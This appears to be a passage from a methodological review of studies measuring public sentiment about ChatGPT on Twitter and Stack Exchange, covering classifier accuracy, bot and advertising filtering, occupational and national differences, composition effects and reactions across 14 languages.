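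VADER also did badly in a check at the University of Nottingham. In *The ChatGPT bot is causing panic now*, Heaton, Clos and colleagues (2024) used it to score 88,058 tweets. Two reviewers then labelled 140 of them, ten from each week, and VADER's labels matched theirs only half the time. The reviewers agreed well with each other (kappa 0.776), so the tweets were not too ambiguous to label consistently. The team removed common words, including "not" and "but", possibly before scoring the tweets, which may explain some of the mismatches.

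The most lopsided errors are in a study of the Stack Exchange network, *When Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Intelligence*. Sun, Wang and colleagues compared VADER's labels with human ones on 82 posts and reported an error rate below 0.05%, but by their own counts the labels agree on only 50 posts, or 61%. VADER labelled 31 posts positive, while the human labellers found six. Of VADER's 31, the humans had labelled only three positive and most of the others neutral. A likely reason is that people on these sites ask for help politely, and VADER counts words like "thanks" as positive even when the writer is only asking how to fix some code.

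The three checks of VADER on posts about ChatGPT use slightly different measures, but all give figures between about 50% and 61%, far below the F1 score of 0.96 from its developers' test.

### Comparing the results

Three more studies help separate the effect of the scoring program from the effects of the search term and the period. *ChatGPT in education: global reactions to AI innovations* (Fütterer, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) used VADER to score the English tweets in a collection of 16.7 million. *What Can ChatGPT Do?* (Taecharungroj, 2023) used LDA to sort tweets from the first month into topics but did not score their tone. *Powerful tool or too powerful?* (Ng and Chow, 2024) studied which days and phrases drew the most attention.

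| Study | Search and period | Posts | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiter and colleagues | #ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 to 9 Feb 2023 | 334,808 | XLM-T | 30% positive, 52% neutral, 18% negative |
| Koonchanok and colleagues | #ChatGPT, 5 Dec 2022 to 10 June 2023 | 314,645 | XLM-T | 35% positive, 46% neutral, 19% negative |
| Fütterer and colleagues | "ChatGPT" and related conversations, 30 Nov 2022 to 31 Jan 2023 | 16.7 million | VADER | almost all positive at first, then daily shares near 40% positive, 30% neutral, 30% negative |
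| Heaton and colleagues | "ChatGPT" plus "model", "algorithm", "@openai" or similar, 30 Nov 2022 to 6 Mar 2023 | 88,058 | VADER | weekly average between 0.21 and 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Sun and colleagues | "ChatGPT" on Stack Exchange, to 1 June 2023 | 17,957 | NRCLex, a word-list program, with VADER as a check | mainly positive or neutral, most negative on Stack Overflow |
| Taecharungroj | "ChatGPT" in English, 30 Nov to 31 Dec 2022 | about 233,900 | LDA | ten topics, no sentiment scores |
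| Ng and Chow | "ChatGPT" in English, 1 Dec 2022 to 1 Mar 2023 | 4.25 million | peak detection and phrase counts | six peaks of attention, no overall sentiment shares |

The choice of program seems to matter most for the neutral share. The two teams that used XLM-T got results within about six percentage points of each other on every label, even though one covered four more months. VADER's neutral share in the Fütterer study is much lower, at about 30%. That fits VADER's narrow neutral range and the Stack Exchange check, where people labeled 73% of the posts neutral and VADER labeled only 45% neutral.

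The search term could also have affected the results, but none of these teams varied only the search term. Hashtag searches clearly miss most of the conversation. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, searched for "ChatGPT" with or without a hashtag and found 2.1 million English tweets by late March 2023, excluding retweets, more than four times as many as in the hashtag collection that ran until June. The Fütterer team included whole conversations, so some of their tweets are replies that never mention ChatGPT.

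Heaton and colleagues narrowed their search because "ChatGPT" alone returned too many tweets to analyze. Their search terms favored people interested in how ChatGPT works and people who addressed OpenAI by its Twitter name. Customers often tag a company to complain or report a fault, so complaints about the service probably made up a larger share of these results than they would have in a search for "ChatGPT" alone.

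On Stack Exchange, members' opinions of ChatGPT are hard to separate from the subject of each site. Sun and colleagues found the most positive wording on sites about AI, and the most negative wording and the least trust on Stack Overflow. They suggest that programmers had run into ChatGPT's mistakes in code. That may be true, but programmers visit Stack Overflow because something has gone wrong, and their questions are full of words like "error" and "problem". Comparing posts about ChatGPT with other posts from the same site would show how much of the negativity had to do with ChatGPT.

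The largest gap is between software and human readers. In the nine topics that the Adelaide team coded by hand in December 2022, an average of about 70% of tweets were positive, at least twice the share that XLM-T found. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the hand-coded tweets came from the first week. Another reason is that the Adelaide coders often counted playing with ChatGPT as liking it, which a classifier may not do. In both XLM-T studies, neutral tweets were the largest group and positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by less than two to one, so these studies don't support describing the reaction as overwhelmingly positive.

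### Bots, advertisements and cryptocurrency

Many tweets that mentioned ChatGPT were trying to sell something. The teams removed very different amounts of this material:

- The Bielefeld team dropped accounts that tweeted more often than once every two hours on average, which removed only 15 accounts.
- The Fütterer team deleted 283 accounts that looked automated, with about 80,000 tweets, or 0.5% of the total. They also deleted clusters of repetitive advertisements.
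- Miyazaki and colleagues used a bot-detection program called Botometer. They removed 13,315 accounts, fewer than 1% of all those in their data, but these had posted 872,893 tweets, equal to 17% of everything the team had collected.
- Koonchanok and colleagues removed almost a third of their tweets by dropping the most active 1% of users, near-identical posts and anything that matched a list of advertising and cryptocurrency keywords.

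Even strict filters left some promotion in the Indianapolis data, where cryptocurrency was still the most common topic among the business and finance accounts.

Promotional tweets can distort an average because advertisers write cheerfully. Miyazaki's team found that the average sentiment of tweets with the hashtags #AI and #ArtificialIntelligence jumped in early 2023, but cryptocurrency was the only topic in which sentiment changed sharply. The words that best distinguished the tweets after ChatGPT's launch from earlier ones included "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange. Someone who saw only the average might have concluded that ChatGPT had made people like AI more.

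The Nottingham team saw a similar surge in their ChatGPT data. One of their seven topics, with top words such as "coin", "crypto" and "token", grew sharply at the end of the period, and some of the tweets they read advertised livestreams about trading. A simple explanation is what Miyazaki and colleagues call "hashtag hijacking", in which promoters add a popular term to their tweets so that more people will see them. The Nottingham team instead suggests a link to Elon Musk's resignation from OpenAI's board, but Musk had left in 2018.

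Some of the marketing came from accounts that were not bots. Ng and Chow list the five most common emojis for each of the first 13 weeks, and only the hand pointing downwards appears every week. People use it to direct readers to the rest of a thread or to a link, often a list of tips. During one of the peaks of attention they studied, technology accounts and bots promoted guides and courses on writing better prompts. A human reader might label such a tweet as favorable to ChatGPT, and its author may well have been sincere, but also stood to gain from the excitement.

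### Six days of heavy attention

To find out what people were arguing about, which monthly percentages don't show, Ng and Chow of the National University of Singapore looked for days when mentions of ChatGPT rose sharply. They measured the prominence of each peak, meaning its height above the higher of the low points on either side. For example, if daily mentions climb from 30,000 to 80,000, dip to 50,000 and then climb past 80,000, the first peak has a prominence of 30,000. They found 23 peaks, kept the six with a prominence above 20,000, and read some of the most-liked tweets from those days, along with the replies.

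The first of the six peaks came when ChatGPT passed a million users. People were excited about what it could do for creative work, while critics complained that it invented citations. Later peaks were about its uses in business and then its effect on exams and essays, with some people comparing it to a calculator. People then argued about bias, because ChatGPT would write about some political, racial or religious groups but refuse to write about others. At another peak, people gave it moral dilemmas, such as a choice between using a racial slur and setting off an atomic bomb. At the last peak, they debated whether it reflected human knowledge or merely repeated it like a parrot.

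Complaints about OpenAI's restrictions came up at each of the last three peaks. Like the TikTok users who found the content filters too strict, some of these critics wanted ChatGPT to do more.

Ng and Chow also listed the most frequent phrases of each week and sorted them into positive, negative and neutral. The lists help show when an argument was circulating, but they are an unreliable measure of opinion. "Blockchain trilemma", a technical term from cryptocurrency, is listed as negative, and "trust and safety", a common name for a company's moderation department, as positive. "Fossil fuels" is among the negative phrases for the week before Christmas, which Ng and Chow interpret as a concern about environmental ethics. The phrase alone doesn't show whether people were worried about ChatGPT's energy use or objected to something it had written about fuel. The counts also include retweets,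 so one popular tweet could put a phrase on the list.

### Complaints about false answers

AI researchers call it a hallucination when a chatbot states something false as if it were true. Ng and Chow found that people were using the word in the first week, and "fake citations to papers" was among the most frequent negative phrases in late February. Miyazaki and colleagues examined about three million tweets up to late March and wrote that hallucinations did not emerge in their analysis. The closest thing they found was the word "fake" in tweets by streamers, people who broadcast live video online.

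The researchers' method made complaints about false answers hard to find. They grouped the tweets by topic with BERTopic and examined only the five largest topics for each of a few occupations, chosen because their tweets were unusually positive or negative. BERTopic may group a complaint about an invented court case with other tweets about law, and one about a wrong sum with tweets about mathematics, so complaints about false answers could be common overall without forming one of the five largest topics. The data also covered image generators such as Midjourney, whose critics were more concerned about the use of artists' work.

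Ng and Chow were much more likely to notice these complaints, because a phrase only had to be frequent for one week to make their list. They also read the most-liked tweets, so they could recognize a complaint about false answers however it was worded.

Other studies confirm that people were complaining. Taecharungroj read the tweets that LDA had assigned to a topic with at least 90% probability, and most of those in the topic about answering questions criticized ChatGPT's performance. "It hallucinates nonsense just as easily as commonly accepted fact," one person wrote. Similarly, tweets that tested ChatGPT's answers were the least positive of the Adelaide team's nine topics. In the Bielefeld team's sample of 20 negative tweets from January, 13 expressed frustration with ChatGPT, and factual errors were one of the main reasons. The Indianapolis team found that "references" was among the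 five most common topics for people in research and in healthcare, though it was not in the top six overall. Invented references are a plausible reason, since people in both fields depend on citations.

None of these studies measured what share of all tweets complained about false answers. The complaint was clearly present on Twitter from the start. Miyazaki's team had too little evidence to suggest that it wasn't a dominant concern, but phrase lists and popular tweets can't show that it was. To find out, researchers would have to draw a random sample of tweets and have people check each one for the complaint.

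### Why the trends differ

The Bielefeld and Indianapolis results probably conflict in part because the studies ended on different dates. In the Nottingham data, average sentiment stayed between about 0.27 and 0.31 until late January, fell to 0.21 in the week of 1 February and was back at 0.275 three weeks later. The Bielefeld team stopped collecting on 9 February, close to the bottom of that dip. A longer study might have also recorded a recovery, which would be compatible with the higher figure the Indianapolis team found in June. The starting dates matter less, because the Bielefeld average was still rising during the first five days, which the Indianapolis data lack.

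Heaton and colleagues link the February dip to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription that OpenAI announced on 1 February. Their evidence is thin, because they read only ten tweets from that week, and the complaints they describe are mostly about wrong answers and bias. The phrases that Ng and Chow list for the same fortnight include "political bias" and "racial slur". A dispute about bias is therefore at least as good an explanation for the dip as the new price. As with the school bans, the unpleasant subject could also have lowered VADER's scores without changing anyone's opinion.

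Something similar may have happened with the negativity that faded by June. ChatGPT was often unavailable in its first two months, and the Nottingham team links a small dip in late December to outages. If complaints about access became rarer as the service improved, the negative share would have fallen even if people liked ChatGPT no better than before.

Sentiment could also have improved because people moved on to subjects they felt better about. By June, the most common topics in the Indianapolis data were Bard, Google's rival chatbot, and language models in general, followed by marketing, which drew mostly favorable tweets. To see whether sentiment also changed within topics, Koonchanok and colleagues compared the first 12 weeks with the following 13. Tweets about education, healthcare, art and prompt writing became more positive and less negative. Tweets about jobs and cybersecurity,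 mostly negative at first, hardly changed, and those about lawyers became more negative. The change in subjects therefore doesn't fully explain the overall improvement, although BERTopic left almost half of the tweets without a topic.

The stricter filtering in Indianapolis may also have contributed, but it is hard to guess how it affected the trend without knowing how the number of advertisements changed over time. Neither team followed the same accounts from month to month, so both trends could reflect new people joining the conversation and earlier ones leaving.

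## Who was speaking, and when they joined

The average tone of tweets about ChatGPT can change because people change their minds or because different people start tweeting. To tell which happened, researchers need to know something about the users. Two teams worked out users' jobs from their Twitter profiles and compared what people in different occupations wrote about AI. One team also recorded when each user first mentioned ChatGPT, and concluded that the conversation became more critical because sceptics joined late.

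### Reading a job from a profile

Twitter didn't ask users for their occupation, so the main clue is a short profile in which people write whatever they like. Many mention no job.

Sloan, Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *Who Tweets?*, tested a simple way to identify people's jobs from these profiles. They searched British users' profiles for any of 28,019 job titles on an official list and took the first match, which gave a job for 32,032 people. Three of the researchers then checked the same 1,000 results. All three rejected 24% of the jobs and accepted 58%, and they disagreed about the rest. Many of the mistakes came from ordinary words such as "member", "head" and "supporter", which are also job titles on the list.

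Hobbies were harder to separate from jobs. "Actor", "artist" and "writer" were among the most common titles the researchers accepted, but they couldn't tell whether Twitter had unusually many creative workers or many people who wrote and painted in their spare time. This uncertainty matters for studies of reactions to ChatGPT because artists' and writers' reactions stand out most.

Miyazaki and colleagues also matched words, but chose them more carefully. They combined a US government list of occupations with one from the job site Indeed, looked for the most frequent matches in users' profiles, and kept the 30 they judged to be real occupations. This removes "member" and "head", but someone who draws as a hobby can still be counted as an illustrator. The team doesn't report how often the method identified a person's job correctly.

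Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to match each profile to a code in the US classification of occupations. This identified a job for 493,946 of 1,606,270 users (31%). Two of the researchers checked 200 profiles, of which 66 had a job, and both accepted the model's code for 56 of those (85%). With only 66 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 93%.

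The check also measures only whether the model read the profile sensibly, since the researchers judged its answers against the same text. Checking against more information can lower the score, as it did for users' countries. The model's answers matched the location field 96% of the time, but when the researchers looked at the whole profile, they thought the country was right for only 83% of users.

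### Pleased lawyers and angry illustrators

Miyazaki and colleagues analyzed three million tweets about generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or computer code. About 1.75 million of the tweets mention ChatGPT. The team used a transformer classifier to estimate the probabilities that each tweet was positive or negative, then subtracted the negative probability from the positive one to score the tweet. They averaged the scores by user and then by occupation, so that a person who tweeted a hundred times counted no more than one who tweeted once.

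They then did the same for a random sample of ordinary tweets by people in the same occupations to get each group's baseline sentiment, because some groups write more negatively than others on any subject. Lawyers, for example, usually tweet in a rather negative tone, so a mildly positive average about AI is a more favorable reaction from them than from a group that is usually cheerful.

To compare the two averages, the team rescaled both to between 0 and 1 and divided the average for tweets about AI by the average for ordinary tweets. If a group's ordinary tweets average 0 on the original scale and its tweets about AI average 0.2, these become 0.5 and 0.6, and the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the group was more positive about AI than about other things.

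Most of the 30 occupations were above 1. Product managers, data scientists, scientists, traders and lawyers were especially positive, while streamers, artists and writers were among the least positive. Illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin.

Their main complaint was that companies had trained image generators on artists' work without permission. One user wrote that Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, "uses datasets based on art theft". Better pictures would not resolve that complaint. It also isn't about ChatGPT, although a study of "generative AI" counts it alongside opinions of chatbots.

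The team also found that 29 of the 30 occupations made up a larger share of the people tweeting about generative AI than of Twitter users in general, and concluded that interest had spread far beyond technology workers. But the team had chosen those 30 because they were the most common among people who tweeted about generative AI, so this result was likely from the start and is less informative than the differences in tone.

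### Exposure to AI

If people mainly feared for their jobs, those in the occupations that AI could affect most should have been the most negative. Economists had estimated each occupation's "exposure" to AI both by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents and by surveying people about how AI relates to its tasks. Miyazaki and colleagues compared both estimates with each occupation's sentiment ratio.

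Using the survey-based estimate, they found that people in more exposed occupations were more positive, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure made people fearful. The correlation was 0.706, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the differences in sentiment that goes along with exposure, about half.

Much of this depends on illustrators. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.468 and the share to about a fifth. The reported p-values imply that only 16 of the 30 occupations had an exposure score, so 15 remain without illustrators. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.8. The patent-based estimate gives a correlation of only 0.262, which could easily be due to chance.

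The evidence is better for chatbots alone. The team found a correlation of 0.731 between exposure to language AI and sentiment about chatbots. Without illustrators it was 0.557, and even the lower figure is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between exposure to image AI and sentiment about image generators was 0.315, but it rose to 0.404 without illustrators, so they don't fit the pattern for the technology that concerns them most.

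Exposure is also a broad idea. It shows that AI is relevant to a job, but does not distinguish a tool that speeds up the work from one that replaces the worker. A data scientist and a translator might both score highly but have very different prospects.

### Screenshots

Many people posted screenshots of their conversations with ChatGPT. Miyazaki and colleagues identified these images by the distinctive background colours ChatGPT used for questions and answers. They then used text-recognition software to extract 93,623 prompts.

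BERTopic sorted the prompts into topics. The largest was Covid vaccines, with 650 prompts, such as "Are the covid vaccines safe?" It was followed by rap lyrics (637), translation (583), role-playing games (547) and rhyming poems (445). The top ten also included recipes, writing tweets and drawing pictures out of keyboard characters.

These ten topics account for 4,691 prompts, only 5% of the total, so the main finding is how varied the prompts were. The list is not a reliable ranking of what people used ChatGPT for, also because it covers only what they thought worth sharing. People were probably less likely to post an email ChatGPT had tidied up than a funny rap or an outrageous answer about vaccines.

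Tweets with prompts about translation, poems or games were mostly more positive than the same occupations' usual tweets. Those about Covid and AI models had the lowest ratios, 0.87 and 0.90. This fits the Adelaide team's finding that people were happiest when playing with ChatGPT and less happy when testing what it knew. But a tweet about vaccines may sound negative because of the pandemic, whatever its writer thought of ChatGPT's answer.

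### Programmers came early and writers later

Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets, in all languages, that mentioned ChatGPT between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. They measured stance, meaning whether people were for or against ChatGPT, instead of sentiment. Theirs is the first large study covered here to do so directly. They had tried several ready-made sentiment classifiers but rejected them after checking the labels by hand.

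GPT-4o mini labelled each tweet as favorable, neutral or unfavorable towards "ChatGPT and its impact". One of the researchers then labelled 500 random tweets, and the model agreed on 87% of them (kappa 0.78). VADER and XLM-T had done much worse in earlier checks. Stance is hard even for people to label, and three members of the team who independently labelled an earlier set of 500 tweets reached only moderate agreement. The instructions also counted "concerns" as unfavorable, so someone who admired ChatGPT but expected it to destroy jobs could be counted as a critic. Overall, 31% of tweets were favorable and 51% were neutral, almost the same shares as the Bielefeld team found.

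To compare occupations, the team used O*NET, a US government database that rates the level of writing, programming and mathematics each job requires. They estimated the effect of each skill while holding the other two skills and national culture constant. The table converts their results into percentages for one extra level of skill.

| One more level of | Rate of joining the conversation | Odds of a favorable rather than neutral tweet | Odds of an unfavorable rather than neutral tweet |
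|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 10% higher | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Mathematics | no clear difference | 9% higher | 6% lower |
| Writing | 3% lower | 10% lower | no clear difference |

People "joined" when they first tweeted about ChatGPT, whether or not they had used it. Statisticians, security analysts, programmers and web developers were among the first, while authors, editors and technical writers tended to join later.

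The paper's abstract groups programming and mathematical jobs together, describing people in them as joining the discussion earlier and being more positive. In the table, however, programming is associated with joining early, and mathematics with approval. Programmers may still have been favorable on average, since many programming jobs require some mathematics, but people whose jobs required more programming and no more mathematics were not noticeably more favorable.

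The differences are also small. If 31% of a group's tweets are favorable, one extra level of writing skill lowers that to about 29%, and one level is more than the typical gap between two jobs in the data. The Indianapolis team had also found little variation in sentiment across 23 broad job categories.

### Why exposed jobs approved and writing jobs approved less

Miyazaki and colleagues found more approval in jobs exposed to AI, while Rauchfleisch and colleagues found less approval in jobs that require a lot of writing. This seems odd because writing is one of the things ChatGPT does best, so those jobs should be highly exposed.

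Both can be true because exposure covers much more than writing. Data scientists are also exposed to AI, and ChatGPT could help them with code without doing the whole job. If many exposed occupations are technical, more exposed occupations will also tend to be more approving. Rauchfleisch and colleagues removed much of this technical advantage by comparing jobs that require the same level of mathematics and programming, to see what writing adds. Miyazaki's team found that lawyers, who write a great deal, were among the most positive groups, while writers were among the more negative.

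The measures also differ. Miyazaki's team adjusted for how each group usually tweets and included tweets about image generators. Rauchfleisch's team did not adjust for this and looked only at tweets that mentioned ChatGPT.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that writing skill predicted fewer favorable tweets about ChatGPT and more neutral ones, but made no difference to unfavorable ones. They suggest that people in writing jobs saw ChatGPT as a threat, but people who feel threatened should post more unfavorable tweets. Journalists and editors often share news without giving an opinion, so a habit of neutral reporting could produce the same result. The team could test this by leaving journalists out and checking whether the effect remains.

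### The children's book

Some creative workers were angry. On 10 December 2022, a Twitter user announced that he had spent a weekend with ChatGPT, Midjourney and other AI tools and published a children's book. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that writers, editors, art directors and other creative workers posted a burst of unfavorable tweets after his tweet spread.

The paper reprints ten of the most shared responses. One writer, whose sister had recently drawn 70 illustrations and a cover for a big publisher for about $3,000, asked what AI would do to artists who were already badly paid. Another found it "dystopian" to teach children moral lessons with a machine-made book. A Spanish teacher asked people not to buy the book, fearing that no human-made culture would be left.

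Eight of the ten tweets mention art, artists or illustrations, and none of them, as reprinted, names ChatGPT. They probably got into the data because they quoted the original tweet, which did name it. Some of what was labeled as opposition to ChatGPT on these days was therefore anger at image generators, the same grievance that made the illustrators in Miyazaki's study so negative.

An occupation label can also leave out a lot about a person's work. One writer describes themselves as a children's author and illustrator, but the model labels them "Graphic Designers", so the statistical analysis would assign them a graphic designer's writing level.

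### National culture

Rauchfleisch and colleagues also linked users to countries and compared the countries' scores on three scales developed by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. The individualism scale measures how much people are expected to look after themselves rather than a wider group, the uncertainty avoidance scale measures how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguity, and the power distance scale measures how readily people accept unequal power.

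Individualism had the clearest effect. Users in more individualistic countries joined the discussion earlier but were less favorable. The results imply that a tweet from a country 50 points higher on the 100-point individualism scale had about 35% higher odds of being unfavorable rather than neutral. Sweden, Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands were among the early countries, and Pakistan, Brazil, Thailand and Nigeria were among the later ones. Users in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance posted slightly fewer favorable tweets, while power distance made no clear difference.

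The team had expected individualism to correlate with approval, as it had in an American survey. They suggest that people in individualistic countries saw ChatGPT as a threat to their autonomy or creativity. However, a national score describes a country's average, not the people who tweeted. For example, people who tweeted about ChatGPT in Nigeria may have been more likely to work in technology than those in Sweden. The team could not fully adjust for this because they didn't know the jobs of 56% of the users whose country was known.

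### How an average can fall when nobody changes their mind

A composition effect is a change in an average that comes from different people joining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people tweet about ChatGPT in December and 3,000 more join in January. Each person has a stance between −1 (against) and 1 (for). If w is the share of early joiners, then

average = w × early joiners' average + (1 − w) × later joiners' average

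| | 1,000 early joiners | 3,000 later joiners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 0.40 | not yet tweeting | 0.40 |
| January, if nobody changes their mind | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| January, if early joiners cool | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| January, if early joiners grow keener | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The overall average falls by at least half in every January scenario, even when the early joiners like ChatGPT more than before. The second and third rows have the same average, so someone who saw only the average could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

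Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found that the average Reddit comment became shorter over the years. But when they grouped users by the year they joined, the comments of those who stayed grew longer over time, after an initial drop. The overall average fell because many new users joined each year and wrote shorter comments.

Even without newcomers, the mix of people speaking can change from day to day. In *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (2016) studied tweets about the candidates in the 2012 US presidential election. The most active 1% of users wrote 40% of the tweets, and men's share fell by eight percentage points on the day of the first debate. Diaz and colleagues concluded that a change in average sentiment is more likely to reflect who is talking than a real change of opinion.

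Cryptocurrency promoters who took up AI hashtags also shifted the average sentiment about AI, in their case upward. Miyazaki and colleagues sorted 855,589 tweets with #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence into six topics. The number of people using these hashtags was steady until about December 2022, then rose quickly. Cryptocurrency's share of the tweets grew sharply at the same time.

### Did the early joiners change their minds?

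Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that the conversation about ChatGPT became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, not because early users changed their minds. They make the same claim in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version.

Their main evidence is a comparison of users by date of first tweet. For each day later that users first tweeted, their average stance was about 0.001 lower on the scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 0.06 lower over the nine weeks. The comparison adjusts for skills and national culture, so later joiners were slightly less favorable than earlier ones with similar jobs in similar countries.

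But the team did not follow the same users over time. They gave each user a single average for the whole period, and users posted only 2.4 tweets each on average, so many must have joined and tweeted just once, on the same date. If everyone had become a little more critical in January, people who joined in January would have looked more critical than people who tweeted once in December, even if the two groups had started with identical opinions. The analysis therefore can't be used to tell whether later joiners were more sceptical to begin with or whether opinion in general had changed by the time they joined.

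The occupational results don't supply the missing evidence. People in writing jobs joined later and were less favorable, but their rate of joining was only 3% lower per level of skill, which is too little to change the mix of users much. Controlling for joining date also barely changed the estimated effect of writing. The results for individualism are evidence against the claim, because the countries that joined later were more favorable, which should have raised the average.

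Some evidence suggests that later joiners had different interests. *Investigating Quantitative-Qualitative Topical Preference* (Fukuma and Noda, 2023) compared Japanese tweets about ChatGPT by early and late joiners. Early joiners wrote more about the technology's future, while late joiners wrote more about making good use of existing AI and about its limits. People who write about limits may sound more critical, but a difference in topics doesn't show that anyone's opinion stayed the same.

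Miyazaki and colleagues came closer to testing whether individuals changed. They took 100 users from each of their 30 occupations and collected these users' tweets with the two AI hashtags in the 60 days before and after each user first mentioned a generative AI tool. They set each user's first mention as day 0, fitted one straight line to the daily averages before that day and another to those after, and measured the jump between the lines.

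More people tweeted about AI after day 0, but overall sentiment did not jump. Among the 30 occupations, only illustrators, content creators and data scientists changed significantly, and all three became more positive. With 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two such results would be likely by chance. The jump for illustrators is especially surprising given their hostility to image generators. Miyazaki's team suggests illustrators were impressed at first and turned against the technology later.

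This test is consistent with people mostly keeping their opinions, but it doesn't show that they did. Each daily average covers whoever used an AI hashtag that day, so the people before and after day 0 may not be the same, and the increase in numbers shows that some were new. This change in who was posting could hide a real change in people's opinions. The test also concerns AI in general, and some of the first mentions were of tools released years before ChatGPT.

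A direct test would compare tweets by the same accounts in December and late January. Rauchfleisch and colleagues knew which account posted each tweet, so they could make this comparison for anyone who posted in both months. It would still leave out people who lost interest and stopped tweeting, and Barbosa and colleagues found that Reddit users who stay for a long time and those who leave early differ from the start.

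## Reactions in languages other than English

Most of the studies so far used only English tweets. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) compared tweets in 14 languages and found that those about chatbots were more positive than ordinary tweets only in English and French.

### Fourteen languages, fourteen classifiers

The team searched Twitter for tweets from June 2020 to 2 May 2023 that named any of 12 AI tools. After removing likely bots and other noise, they had 6.86 million tweets from 2.3 million users. English made up 59% of the tweets and Japanese 21%, while Dutch, the smallest group, had 28,050 tweets. About 4.4 million tweets named ChatGPT.

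It is hard for one program to label sentiment well in 14 languages, so the team used a different classifier for each. They scored each tweet from −1 to 1, using the same formula as Miyazaki's team. But one classifier may give lower scores than another, so a 0.2 in Korean may not be equivalent to a 0.2 in English. The team therefore also scored 50,000 random tweets from 2022 in each language as a baseline. The table lists the languages from most to least favorable to chatbots, relative to that baseline.

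| Language | Ordinary tweets | Chatbots | Difference | Image generators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.051 | 0.130 | +0.079 | 0.280 | +0.229 |
| English | 0.116 | 0.175 | +0.059 | 0.334 | +0.218 |
| Turkish | 0.222 | 0.166 | −0.056 | 0.455 | +0.233 |
| Spanish | −0.277 | −0.349 | −0.072 | −0.110 | +0.167 |
| Korean | 0.279 | 0.199 | −0.080 | 0.352 | +0.073 |
| German | −0.029 | −0.118 | −0.089 | 0.070 | +0.099 |
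| Chinese | 0.026 | −0.095 | −0.121 | −0.088 | −0.114 |
| Portuguese | −0.174 | −0.297 | −0.123 | −0.143 | +0.031 |
| Arabic | 0.286 | 0.127 | −0.159 | 0.371 | +0.085 |
| Japanese | 0.263 | 0.064 | −0.199 | 0.149 | −0.114 |
| Dutch | 0.531 | 0.117 | −0.414 | 0.771 | +0.240 |
| Russian | 0.379 | −0.040 | −0.419 | 0.140 | −0.239 |
| Indonesian | 0.123 | −0.374 | −0.497 | 0.170 | +0.047 |
| Italian | −0.047 | −0.599 | −0.552 | 0.206 | +0.253 |

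Japanese tweets about chatbots had a mildly positive average sentiment score of 0.064, but they were noticeably less positive than ordinary Japanese tweets, which averaged 0.263. Korean tweets about chatbots had the highest score of the 14 languages, above English, but still scored below ordinary Korean tweets. Without the comparison to ordinary tweets, the reaction would seem positive in half of the languages.

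The baseline of ordinary tweets includes greetings, thanks and messages to pop stars, so a drier subject can fall below the average even if nobody dislikes it. Tweets about another new technology would make a fairer comparison.

Tweets about image generators scored as more positive than those about chatbots in all 14 languages, and above the baseline in 11. Murayama and colleagues suggest that enthusiasts dominated the discussion of image generators, while ChatGPT attracted a wider public, including people worried about their jobs. Words like "destroy" and "dangerous" were typical of negative tweets about chatbots but not of those about the other tools. Another likely reason is that people often post the pictures they make, and "beautiful" may describe the picture rather than the tool. That would also help explain why image generators scored so well even though illustrators were so angry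 about them.

### How far to trust the scores

The team checked the classifier for each language by reading 50 of the collected tweets in that language. Accuracy ranged from 66% in Russian to 88% in Japanese and Chinese. With so few tweets, the true figure for Russian could be from about 53% to 79%. Subtracting the baseline removes a bias that affects all tweets in a language equally, but not one that affects only tweets about AI.

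Italian tweets about chatbots had an average score of −0.599, while those about language models such as GPT-4 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot averaged +0.311. Italians are unlikely to have felt so differently about ChatGPT and GPT-4, since GPT-4 was the model inside the paid version of ChatGPT. The classifier may have been reacting to the name "ChatGPT". Replacing the name with a neutral word and scoring the tweets again would test this.

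The words most typical of negative Chinese tweets include "merchant", "refund" and "in stock", and those typical of positive tweets include "search engine" and "mathematics". Murayama and colleagues took the technical words as a sign that Chinese speakers had a more practical attitude to AI. But the word lists may reflect SnowNLP, the program they used for Chinese, more than the views of the people tweeting. SnowNLP's developer trained it mainly on product reviews, where a mention of a refund is usually negative.

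These doubts apply most to the size of the differences. The English and French results are also small, below 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the order of languages next to each other in the table means little.

### Who uses Twitter in each language

To compare how much people talked about AI, the team calculated an interest index:

index = (AI tweets in the language ÷ its usual daily tweets) / (AI tweets in English ÷ usual daily tweets in English)

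The index is defined as 1.00 for English. It was 1.67 for Chinese, 1.08 for French, 0.94 for German, 0.46 for Japanese, 0.41 for Spanish, 0.14 for Arabic and 0.07 for Korean. The paper also gives 1.12 for Indonesian, but this is probably a misprint, since the paper's tweet counts imply about 0.11.

The Chinese figure reflects a small and unusual group, probably more interested in technology than most people, so it doesn't show that people in China were the most interested. China blocks Twitter, so people tweeting in Chinese are mostly outside the mainland or have found a way around the block. Judging by the index and the tweet counts, there were only about a fiftieth as many ordinary tweets in Chinese as in English. More than 40% of the Chinese-language accounts were less than three years old, a much higher share than in other languages.

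In Japan, by contrast, Twitter is a mainstream platform where people discuss all kinds of topics, including trains and television. Such a broad group of users would devote a smaller share of their tweets to AI, and might be less excited about it, than a narrow group of enthusiasts.

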